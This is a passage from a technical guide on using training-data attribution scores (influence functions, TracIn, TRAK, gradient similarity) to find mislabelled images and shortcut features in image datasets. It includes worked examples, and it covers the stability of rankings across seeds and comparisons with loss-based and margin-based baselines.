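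B's low raw score is a fair estimate of one such image's effect, as with a single tagged horse. But a thousand images like B have a combined score of −17.1, more than 50 times A's score, and none of them would rank near the top of the list.

Using the model's own answer as the label for the test image does not help. If the inspector labels the test cow "sheep", the image's residual becomes (+0.1, −0.1). Every score changes sign and shrinks by a factor of nine, so A's score is still 19 times B's.

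*An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* describes a related problem: data attribution is itself vulnerable to simplicity bias, the tendency of models to rely on spurious features because they are easy to learn. In the example, B's gradient is small because the fence makes B easy.

The cosine also has a weakness, which is that a sheep with the same features as B would get −0.95 whether or not anything was wrong with the data. The score depends only on how alike the images look to the model and whether their labels differ. The top of a cosine ranking can therefore consist of lookalikes with nothing wrong with them, and the inspector still has to work out what they share.

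### After the model memorises the wrong label

The model has not yet fitted image A. If more training raises A's probability of "sheep" to 0.99 and changes nothing else, A's residual will equal B's.

| | A before memorisation | A after memorisation | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recorded label | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Feature match with test image | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Dot product with test gradient | −0.324 | −0.0036 | −0.0171 |
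| Cosine with test gradient | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.95 |
| Self-influence (dot product) | 1.62 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The dot product now ranks B above A for the test image, and self-influence no longer separates the two. Yet leaving A out of training would still greatly change the model's prediction on A. If the probability the model gives "sheep" for A fell back to 0.1, the loss on A would rise from 0.01 to 2.30. A's final gradient is small because the model has already fitted the wrong label.

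Earlier checkpoints can recover that adjustment, which is one reason to use TracIn. With two classes and unit-length features, self-influence at a checkpoint is $2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label. Suppose $p$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 at three checkpoints for image A, and 0.8, 0.97 and 0.99 for image B. With equal weights, self-influence adds up to 2.12 for A and 0.082 for B. A checkpoint can also be too early to separate the two images. Before training, the model gives each image's recorded label a probability of about 0.5, so their self-influences are nearly equal.

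The inverse Hessian can recover the signal from the final model alone. An image with probability $p$ for its recorded label adds $2p(1-p)/n$ to the curvature along its own gradient, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Suppose no other image shares A's features, while 1,000 sheep, including B, have exactly the same features and probability. The curvature along B's gradient is then 1,000 times the curvature along A's. Putting this into the influence formula gives a self-influence of

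$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2(1-p)^2}{2p(1-p)/n} = \frac{1-p}{p} \approx 0.0101$$

for A and a thousandth of that for B. The gradients are equally long, but the other 999 sheep would hold the prediction for B in place if B were missing, and nothing would do the same for A. The value for A is still far below the true change of 2.29, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight. For a ranking, only the order matters.

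Damping can undo this. With 50,000 training images, the curvature is about 0.0000004 along A's gradient and 0.0004 along B's. A damping of $\lambda = 0.1$ is far larger than both, so A's self-influence is only 1.004 times B's. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, it is still 39 times B's. Anyone using influence functions to find memorised label errors should therefore try several values of $\lambda$, including small ones.

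The inverse Hessian makes shortcuts harder to find, though, because it shrinks the effect of any direction that many images share, including a shortcut. By this argument, influence functions should find wrong labels well and shortcuts badly.

### Scores on planted faults

Yolcu and colleagues planted both faults and tested for each. In the label test, they flipped randomly chosen labels and ranked the training images by self-influence. The score is the area under the recall curve, rescaled so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes it equal to the AUC.

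The shortcut test adds a mark (a small box in the centre or a frame round the edge) to some training images of one class and retrains the model. It then adds the same mark to images from other classes and keeps only those that the model now assigns to the marked class. The mark probably changed these predictions, so a good ranking should put the marked training images first.

The 2024 version of the paper, in which DualDA was still called DualView, has a striking contrast on MNIST:

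| Ranking | Flipped labels | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| Random order | 0.5 | About 0.03 |

Influence functions ranked nearly all the mislabelled images near the top and the marked images further down. Gradient similarity ranked the marked images first, as the fence example would suggest.

Its score of 0.030 on labels is so far below chance that nearly all the mislabelled images must have been at the bottom of the ranking, and reversing the ranking would give 0.970. The ranking cannot come from the cosine of each gradient with itself, which is 1 for every image. It probably reflects how well each image's gradient agrees with those of other images. The gradient of a mislabelled image tends to point away from those of correctly labelled images that look like it, so its agreement would be unusually low. If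 this explanation is right, gradient similarity can also find wrong labels, provided that the inspector looks for low agreement.

On CIFAR-10, only 72 test images were usable for the shortcut test, so the scores are averages over a small and unusual group. The low number also suggests that most marked images kept their original class, and so that the model relied only weakly on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 85% of predictions to switch, so they would probably not have counted this as a shortcut model.

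The 2025 version does not repeat the full contrast. It gives no label score for gradient cosine, because of the ties, or for influence functions computed with LiSSA, because computing self-influence for the whole training set would take too long. It does test the same idea in a different way, within a single method.

When DualDA's margin penalty $C$ is very small, every training image misses the margin and gets the same coefficient for its own class. Scores within a class then depend only on how well each image's features match those of the test image. With a larger $C$, a shortcut can help an image clear the margin, which reduces its coefficient to zero. On MNIST, DualDA failed the shortcut test with $C$ at $10^{-5}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$, and got a perfect score at $10^{-9}$. The features were the same throughout, so the coefficients must account for the difference.

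Yolcu and colleagues found a similar result in a related test. They merged pairs of dissimilar classes and checked whether the top-ranked training images came from the test image's original class. Lowering $C$ raised the score from 0.72 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.45 to 0.70 on Animals with Attributes 2, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

The label results fit the residual argument less well. On Animals with Attributes 2, a larger $C$ brought label detection close to perfect, as expected, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the choice of $C$ had no effect. With equal coefficients, self-influence depends only on the length of the feature vector, so label detection should get worse at the smallest values of $C$. The argument evidently leaves something out, perhaps that mislabelled images also have unusual features.

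Choosing $C$ in this way has two practical problems. First, on Animals with Attributes 2, most measures of agreement between DualDA and the original network were highest at $C = 10^{-3}$, so DualDA may describe the network less faithfully at a value that is good for finding shortcuts. Second, the paper's main rankings allow a different $C$ for DualDA in each test. Someone inspecting an unexamined dataset does not know where the faults are, so they could tune $C$ that way only by planting some faults first.

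In the same comparison, the dot product and the cosine ordered the training set very differently. Yolcu and colleagues ranked the images by their average absolute score over the test images and retrained on parts of the ranking. On MNIST, retraining on the top tenth by dot product gave a test accuracy of 98.31%, and retraining on the bottom tenth gave 72.66%. With the cosine, the accuracies were 94.50% and 93.93%. The dot product thus separated images that help the model a lot from images that add little, while the cosine barely did. On Animals with Attributes 2, however, the top tenth by dot product gave only 56.75%, against 82.41% for the cosine, so the dot product is not better at choosing training data in general.

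A method's average rank across many tests is a poor guide to how well it finds one particular fault. Yolcu and colleagues place DualDA fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on Animals with Attributes 2, averaged over all their measures. Among nine methods, one that came first at finding mislabelled examples and last at finding shortcuts would have an average rank of five, the same as a method that came fifth on both.

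The *quanda* toolkit (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) lets users run such tests separately. It includes ready-made benchmarks with altered datasets and trained models, so that different methods can be tested on the same planted faults. It has one function for ranking training images for a given test image and another for self-influence. Bareeva and colleagues note that small differences in implementation often make results from independent studies hard to compare directly. The toolkit scores a single trained model at a time, which leaves out the averaging over several models that TRAK was designed to use. Much the same group wrote the toolkit and the DualDA papers, so the case for matching the score to the fault would be stronger if others repeated the comparison.

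### Relative influence

*RelatIF* (2020) proposes a middle course between influence functions and the cosine. It reports that influence functions tend to select atypical or misclassified training images that are otherwise unrelated to the test image. Such images have a large effect on the whole model, so they can come up for many different test images. Relative influence compares an image's effect on one test image with its effect on the model overall. One version of the score is

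$$\frac{g(z)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)}{\sqrt{g(z_i)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)}}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary influence score without the factor $1/n$. The denominator is the square root of the training image's self-influence, also without that factor. It measures how much the image changes predictions in general. Another version divides by the length of $H^{-1}g(z_i)$, which measures how far the image moves the parameters.

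The length of a training image's gradient cancels, because doubling it doubles both the numerator and the denominator. For a fixed test image, the score ranks the training images like a cosine with directions reweighted by the inverse Hessian. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the relative scores in the cow example (before memorisation) are −0.255 for A and −1.21 for B. The fenced sheep ranks first, by the same ratio as with the cosine.

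Unlike the cosine, relative influence still separates the images when each is its own test image. The formula above then gives the square root of self-influence, which is 1.27 for A and 0.014 for B. Taking the square root doesn't change the order, so relative influence can rank images for both faults.

The case for using relative influence on shortcuts is still indirect. *RelatIF* presents the method as a source of examples that users find intuitive as explanations, and leaves a large user study to later work. For a dataset that contains spurious samples, it suggests looking at the examples from both ordinary and relative influence. Anyone who has already computed self-influence for every training image to look for wrong labels can do this with little extra computation, because each image's relative score is its ordinary influence divided by the square root of its self-influence.

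## Checking that the ranking survives retraining

Most of the scores described so far can be computed from a single trained model. Retraining the same network on the same images produces different parameters, which can change how the scores rank the images. Anyone about to check the top 500 images should first find out how many stay in the top 500 after another training run.

### Where the variation comes from

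Training runs differ in their random initial parameters and in how the images are shuffled into batches, and even a small difference in order can change an image's score. *f-INE* describes training a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. With influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, one of these images had a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

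*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) varied the initial parameters, the order of the data and the batch size separately, and compared the scores for 200 test examples. Every method was highly sensitive to the initial parameters, especially leave-one-out retraining and influence functions. The order of the data and the batch size also had large effects on the scores.

Approximation error adds to this. A neural network's loss surface is not convex, or bowl-shaped, so different runs can end in places with different curvature, and an influence function's error also differs between runs.

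A score can stay the same from run to run without matching the effect of real retraining. For example, sorting images by file name gives the same ranking every time, but the ranking has nothing to do with the model.

### Do the scores match leave-one-out retraining?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports the best-known negative result. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters. They compared the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings of the training images are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The networks range from small to large, and all were trained with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters.

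| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, the correlation for a tiny network was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, but doing so instead of using an approximate solver made only a marginal difference across network depths. Most of the error must therefore come from treating the removal of an example as a tiny change. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but there the retraining was unreliable. Two more epochs on the full training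 set changed the loss on one test image by 0.679.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of the network's depth or width. They attribute the earlier work's different result to its lack of statistical testing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, they also saw the agreement between predicted and measured changes fall sharply as networks grew. They blame the way researchers check the scores. When they continued training on MNIST after removing an image, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. The measured change was then no longer the small adjustment that an influence function predicts. They also object that a rank correlation of 0.85 can hide large errors in the sizes of the predicted changes. This matters less here, because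 an inspector uses only the ranking.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining doesn't show that a method has failed, because the retraining results are so noisy. In an invented example, removing an image raises a test loss by 0.002 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.001 would take 5,000 models trained with the image and 5,000 without it. No method could predict the difference between two individual models well, because almost all of it is chance.

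They propose predicting how the whole distribution of trained models changes when an image is left out, and show that influence functions already do this approximately, even when the loss is not convex. The proof starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and tracks how the final parameters would change if one image had slightly less weight. If training runs long enough and settles into a local minimum, this change converges to the influence function's estimate, apart from a component along flat directions. In a test on a small regression problem, the two methods' predictions were about 90% correlated late in training. The proof assumes a suitably decreasing learning rate and fast convergence, which ordinary training may not provide.

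On this view, a score from one model is a single noisy sample, and averaging scores over runs estimates an image's average effect. But the average can miss an image's effect on variability. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training images whose removal made a model's output vary less between runs while barely changing its mean.

### Does the ranking repeat?

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly. They trained a two-layer convolutional network from ten random starting points and kept the model from each of the last five epochs, which gave 50 models. The datasets were small enough to repeat this with each training image left out: 150 images of three MNIST digits, and 500 images from CIFAR-10. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average effect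 stood out from the variation between models. A small p-value means that it did. These are the averages over all pairs:

| What varied between runs | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |

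In an ordinary test, p-values average about 0.5 when there is no effect. An average of 0.692 suggests this test is unusually strict, so it is safer to compare the p-values with each other than with the usual cut-off of 0.05. The initial parameters clearly caused more variation than the batch order. The cosine was much steadier than leave-one-out retraining. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because a score should not be steadier than the effect it estimates. On the MNIST subset, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effect.

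Those results mostly concern the effect of one image on another, which is usually tiny. The self-influence of a mislabelled image should be much larger and so easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving 10% of the images the wrong class that scored highest for each, which makes the errors more plausible than random flips. They ranked the images by self-influence separately for each of the 50 models, and the share of errors near the top varied widely from model to model. They published the range only as a chart. Part of the variation must come from the small datasets, since the MNIST subset had only 15 wrong labels and missing one lowers recall by almost seven percentage points. Even so, someone who trained only one model could have had an unusually good or bad ranking without knowing it.

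*f-INE* accounts for variation between training runs in the score itself. It treats influence as how easily a hypothesis test could distinguish models trained with a given image from models trained without it. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the method collects its evidence during one run. After each epoch, it computes the dot product between the test image's gradient and the average gradient of a random batch, once for a batch that includes the training image and once for a batch that doesn't. It then subtracts the same kind of signal, computed with a second, auxiliary model, to remove trends that both models share.

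The method then looks for a threshold that separates the two sets of numbers. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of each set that fall on the wrong side, the score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With 16% of each set on the wrong side, $\mu$ is about 2, as for two normal curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The final score is the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude over all thresholds.

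On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, the average recall of f-INE was 13.85% better than TRAK's and 3.83% better than that of influence functions, but only 0.05% better than TracIn's. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, f-INE did 10.21% better than TRAK and 14.04% better than influence functions, and again about as well as TracIn. TracIn therefore seems to be just as accurate for finding random label errors. The variance of f-INE's recall over three runs was 0.01, against 0.02 for TracIn and influence functions and 0.03 for TRAK, but three runs are too few to take those differences seriously. The clearer gain is that f-INE's top-ranked images on MNIST overlapped much more between runs than those of the other three methods.

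Rankings can also change because some images are interchangeable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints for models of tabular data. The stability score for individual training tasks was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the attribution scores of tasks from the same source raised stability to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Images that share a shortcut probably behave similarly. Three runs might each put different tagged horses at the top, so the lists share no images even though they all point to the tag.

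### Averaging the runs and comparing the lists

This evidence suggests a simple procedure:

1. Train the network with several seeds, changing the initial parameters as well as the batch order. Several checkpoints from one run are a cheaper substitute, but they all share one starting point.
2. Score every image with each model, convert the scores to ranks, and average the ranks. Averaging raw scores would give too much weight to a model with unusually large gradients.
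3. Set $k$ to the number of images that somebody has time to check, and measure how far the models' top-$k$ lists overlap.
4. Begin with the images that have a good average rank and recur in most of the lists.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose three seeds rank 100 images, and these are the top five by image number:

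| Rank | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 63 |
| 3 | 57 | 57 | 40 |
| 4 | 63 | 21 | 35 |
| 5 | 88 | 74 | 96 |

Seeds 1 and 2 share three images out of seven, an index of 0.43, and so do seeds 1 and 3. Seeds 2 and 3 share two out of eight, or 0.25. The average index is 0.37. Images 12 and 40 are on all three lists, which would almost never happen by chance. Images 57 and 63 are on two lists each. That is weaker evidence, because three random lists of five would have about 0.7 such repeats on average. The other five images appear only once, so checking them can wait.

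A correlation over the whole ranking is a poor substitute for this comparison because it can stay high while the top of the list changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored 75 features of a language model using different samples of 2,000 test prompts. The full lists of weights had cosine similarities of about 0.8, but the Jaccard index for the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. The choice of test examples can therefore change which items rank highest, even without retraining.

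The overlap between single runs also understates how stable the average is. With ten seeds, one can average the scores in two groups of five and compare the resulting lists. If the lists still disagree, more seeds should help, although halving the noise takes four times as many. For a suspected shortcut, counting how many images in each list carry the mark makes more sense than comparing the individual images.

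Averaging attribution scores across retraining runs suits a search for faults in a dataset, since the same images will go into every future model. It is less suitable for explaining why one particular model made a mistake, because models from other runs may not have made the same mistake. An image that ranks high with every seed may still be correctly labelled but unusual.

### Cheaper ensembles

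Using ten seeds takes ten times as much training, scoring and storage as using one. At ten minutes per run, training takes 100 minutes, which is practical for a dataset like CIFAR-10, but ten training runs would be impractical for a very large model.

In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) get several models out of each training run. Their first method uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Each selection produces a slightly different network without further training, and the final score averages over them. They tested how well the scores predicted the outputs of 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. With TRAK, five trained networks with dropout did better than 25 without it, both on MNIST and on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. For influence functions and the gradient dot product on MNIST,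 one network with dropout matched ten separate ones.

Dropout doesn't save scoring time by itself, because each variant needs its own gradients. Deng and colleagues cut TRAK's scoring time by about half by taking the gradients from the original networks and using the variants only for the predicted probabilities. Their second method fine-tunes small add-on modules, called LoRA adapters, on top of one trained network. On a music-generation model, one network with three adapters did about as well as five separate networks, with 78% less training time and 61% less scoring time.

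The experiments behind these savings measured accuracy, but not whether the top of the list stays the same. Dropout variants of one network all share its initial parameters, which were the larger source of variation in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. It is therefore safer to train at least a few networks from scratch and use dropout to add variants of each.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed attribution scores from untrained networks with random parameters. TRAK's scores were still informative and improved as the number of networks grew, while representer points did little better than chance. An untrained network has learned nothing from the labels, so some of the agreement between seeds may only reflect which images any network of that design represents similarly. Ranking the images with a few untrained networks takes little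 compute and shows how much of the top-$k$ list would appear without training.

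## Ranking images to find wrong labels

Influence scores can produce a list of suspect labels in two ways. The first is to score each training image by its influence on the model's prediction for that same image, which requires no test data. The second is to score training images by how much they worsen predictions on test images that the model gets wrong, which requires test images with trustworthy labels.

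### Sorting by self-influence

1. Train the network on the whole training set with the recorded labels, and save checkpoints from early, middle and late in training. Repeat this with several seeds.
2. At each checkpoint, take the dot product of each training image's gradient with itself, and add up the results as in TracIn. Influence functions and TRAK also work here, but the gradient cosine does not.
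3. Convert the scores to ranks and average the ranks over the seeds.
4. Sort the images from highest to lowest self-influence and check them from the top down.

Mislabelled images tend to rank highest because the model gives their labels a low probability for at least part of training, which makes their gradients large.

### Sorting by harm to trusted images

1. Set aside some images, check their labels by hand, and keep them out of training.
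2. Train the network and collect the trusted images that it misclassifies.
3. Compute the influence score of every training image for each of these misclassified images, using the true label.
4. Average each training image's scores, and sort the images with the most harmful first.

The labels in step 1 have to be right. If a trusted picture of a 9 is labelled "4", the method will score correctly labelled 9s in the training set as harmful, and the inspector will waste time checking them.

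A training image can be harmful without being mislabelled, even when every test label is correct. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) gives an example from the original MNIST in which the model classified a test image of a 4 as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images were harmful, and all six were 2s that looked like the misclassified 4.

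There are several ways to combine the scores in step 4. Suppose a training image of a 9 is labelled "4", and the trusted images are one 4 and two 9s. The mislabelled image pushes the model towards answering "4", so it supports the trusted 4 (score +4) and harms the two trusted 9s (scores −3 and −1).

| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 − 3 − 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | (4 + 3 + 1) / 3 | 2.7 |
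| Per-class minimum | The lower of +4 (for the 4) and −3 − 1 (for the 9s) | −4 |

The scores sum to zero, as they would for an image that affects nothing. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation, but an image that supports all three trusted images, with scores of +4, +3 and +1, then has the same average of 2.7. The per-class minimum sums the scores for each class of trusted image and keeps the lowest total, so it still shows that the first image harms the 9s. Leaving out correctly classified trusted images also reduces cancellation. If the model gets the 4 right and both 9s wrong, the first image's average over the two 9s is −2.

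### Comparing the four rankings

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared self-influence with these three combinations in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, first presented at a workshop in 2024. They took a tenth each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), trained on 80% of each sample and treated the other 20% as trusted images. The networks were pretrained on other data, then fine-tuned for a few steps on the faulty set. They computed all the scores with TracIn on the last layer and ran each experiment with five seeds.

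Self-influence was the best of the four methods at finding random label errors, and the plain sum was the worst. In tests with 1% to 30% wrong labels, self-influence did less well when errors were rare. It also did much worse when all the errors were in one class.

Myrtakis and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they knew the error rate and used it to set the threshold. If a ranking flags as many images as there are errors, its precision equals its recall, and random flagging scores 30% when 30% of the labels are wrong but only 1% when 1% are. Some of the drop at low error rates is therefore due to the lower score expected by chance. People who inspect a new dataset don't know the error rate. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the inspector assumes a rate of 10%, they will flag 1,000 images, at least 900 of which are correctly labelled.

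The paper attributes the plain sum's poor result to cancellation, but the sort order may also have contributed. The paper defines positive scores as helpful, then describes ranking every variant from highest to lowest. For the sum and the per-class minimum, that would put the most helpful images first. If the experiments followed this description, they give little evidence of how well either variant works when the most harmful images come first.

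None of the four rankings found odd or corrupted images. Myrtakis and colleagues added images of clothes to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and images of digits to Fashion-MNIST, and labelled each one with a class from its new dataset. They also changed the brightness of some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images or drew stripes on them.

One of the networks classified the foreign images with 100% accuracy, which suggests a reason for the failure. If a few hundred shirts in MNIST all have the label "7", the model learns that shirts are 7s. Each shirt then has a low loss, and leaving one out of training changes almost nothing. An inspector would easily notice a shirt among the digits, but the ranking doesn't flag the shirts for inspection.

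Summing scores over all of training can also hide a fault that was visible early on. On two tabular, non-image datasets, self-influence from the first epoch was much better at finding examples of a rare class than the total over all epochs. The ranking from an early checkpoint may therefore be worth checking separately.

### Errors in one class: MNIST and chest X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues tested the second procedure on labelling bias, where annotators mislabel one group more often than others. They kept only the 4s and 9s of MNIST, almost 6,000 of each, and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s (about 1,190 images) as 4s. They then trained a network with three convolutional layers, computed influence functions using only the diagonal of the Hessian, and averaged each training image's scores over all the misclassified test images.

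Most of the images with flipped labels were harmful on average, while most of the others were supporting. A threshold of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and 0.40% of the others. That is about 1,070 mislabelled images and 42 correctly labelled ones, a precision of about 96%. For one misclassified digit, the ten most harmful training images all had flipped labels, and the ten most supporting were all correctly labelled 9s.

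This result is much better than the comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues would suggest for errors in a single class, but the test conditions were favourable. There were only two classes and every error went the same way, so the misclassified test images were probably mostly 9s that the model classified as 4s. A training image that looks like a 9 but is labelled "4" would worsen the model's predictions on nearly all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues also chose this network because wrong labels clearly hurt its accuracy, and they knew which labels they had flipped when they examined the thresholds. They did not test whether sorting by loss would have done as well.

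The same procedure worked much less well on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative, used a ResNet-18, and computed the full Hessian for its last layer only. Scans with flipped labels still tended to have more harmful scores, but many other scans had harmful scores too, so no threshold separated the two groups nearly as well as on MNIST.

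In the one example shown, three of the ten most harmful training scans were flipped. This is weak evidence that the ranking works, although the paper treats it as meaningfully better than chance. Even if 20% of the whole training set had been flipped, ten random scans would include three or more flipped ones about 32% of the time. The true share was lower, because only positive scans were flipped. If half the scans were positive, the chance would be about 7%. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, so an inspector might have wanted to see them too.

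Jørgensen and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result. The network may not have learned the X-rays well, partly because they had excluded uncertain labels and kept only one scan per patient. Restricting the Hessian to the last layer may also have made the scores less accurate.

The quality of the influence estimate seems to matter when the scores depend on separate validation images. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) argues that these scores are more reliable at parameters where the validation loss is flat. On CIFAR images with noisy labels, its methods had a higher AUC than LiSSA, TracIn and two newer estimators at every noise level.

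### Self-influence on harder images

Self-influence also gets worse as the images get harder. These AUCs are all from experiments with 10% of the labels wrong. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are from *Integrated Influence*, and the ImageNet results are from *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*.

| Training set | Network | TracIn | TRAK | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
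| MNIST, 1,000 images | Four-layer network | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | ResNet-9 | 0.677 | 0.728 | Out of memory |
| ImageNet, 50,000 images | ResNet-18 | 0.544 | 0.597 | – |
| ImageNet, 50,000 images | ViT-B/16 | 0.713 | 0.801 | – |

On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, TracIn had an AUC of 0.544, barely better than chance. Switching to ViT-B/16, a transformer, raised it to 0.713, a far larger improvement than switching from TracIn to TRAK gave. Learning how much weight to give each layer's gradients raised TracIn's AUC further, to 0.615 on the ResNet-18 and 0.836 on the transformer.

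The small training sets probably explain some of the low scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With about 100 images per class, the model has to adjust to fit many correctly labelled images too, so their self-influence is also high. *Integrated Influence* introduces its own attribution method, which did only slightly better than the older methods, with AUCs of 0.885 on MNIST and 0.736 on CIFAR-10.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes ranking the original MNIST images by self-influence, with no labels changed, and checking the top 20 by eye. Sixteen were mislabelled or ambiguous, including two 3s that looked more like 8s, two 7s that looked like 4s or 9s, and a barely legible 2. This shows that the top of the list is worth checking, but not how many of the sixteen were mislabelled rather than ambiguous. It also doesn't show that self-influence was necessary, because sorting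 by loss might have found the same images.

### Sorting by loss

The simplest alternative is to sort the training images by their loss, which takes one pass through the data and no gradients. Koh and Liang found that influence beat loss, but they tested a linear classifier on e-mail. Tan, Wu and colleagues made the same comparison on images in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025). They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

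The table shows the percentage of wrong labels among the top 20% of each ranking. Tan and colleagues call their measure precision but define it as the share of all wrong labels found, which is recall. Precision and recall are equal here because 20% of the labels are wrong and 20% of the images are flagged. The influence methods all use self-influence, except in the row for validation images.

| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
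|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Loss | 28.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Influence function | 42.2 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| EK-FAC | 42.8 | 25.4 | 17.2 |
| GEX | 80.0 | 72.7 | 23.1 |
| TracIn | 79.5 | 76.3 | 46.4 |
| DVE-INF | 81.3 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| Diff-In, validation images | 84.3 | 87.9 | 47.2 |
| Diff-In, self-influence | 91.4 | 88.2 | 53.6 |

Tan and colleagues introduced Diff-In, which follows the model through training, as TracIn does, but also uses second derivatives. Diff-In's two rows compare the two procedures using the same estimator. Self-influence did better on all three datasets, though only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet. DVE-INF also follows the model through training, but saves time by sampling the training steps and shortening the gradients with random projection.

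Ranking by loss did badly, and so did ordinary influence functions, which were no better than random on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Only TracIn, DVE-INF and Diff-In were clearly above chance on all three datasets, and all of them use information from throughout training. They probably did better because the networks had memorised many of the wrong labels by the end of training, so those labels could no longer be identified from the final model. GEX, which is based on how the model changes with some additional training, did well on the two smaller datasets but not on ImageNet.

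The table is therefore clearer evidence for using early checkpoints than for using influence. The loss scores seem to come from the final model alone. A fairer baseline for TracIn would be the average loss over the same checkpoints, which takes much less compute because it needs no gradients.

### Margins, cross-validation and neighbours

Several standard methods for detecting wrong labels don't rely on the final model's loss. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two of them, area under the margin and confident learning, as prominent.

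The margin is the model's raw score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class. The area under the margin averages this over training. Suppose a 9 mislabelled as "4" has margins of −4, −2 and +1 at three epochs, and a correctly labelled 9 has margins of +1, +4 and +6. By the last epoch, the model has memorised the wrong label, so both margins are positive. The averages are −1.7 and +3.7, so the mislabelled image still stands out. Recording the scores during normal training adds almost no overhead.

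Confident learning uses predictions for images that the model did not train on. These predictions usually come from cross-validation, which splits the training set into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the images with that label.

Suppose the threshold for "9" is 0.80. If an image labelled "4" gets a probability of 0.90 for "9", the method counts it as a probable 9 labelled "4". *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes how these counts fill a table of recorded labels against probable labels. The off-diagonal entries estimate how many labels are wrong and which classes annotators confuse.

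A simpler version flags every image whose predicted class differs from its recorded label, then sorts these images by the predicted probability of that label, lowest first. This is the same as sorting by loss, highest first, except that the loss comes from a model that was not trained on the image.

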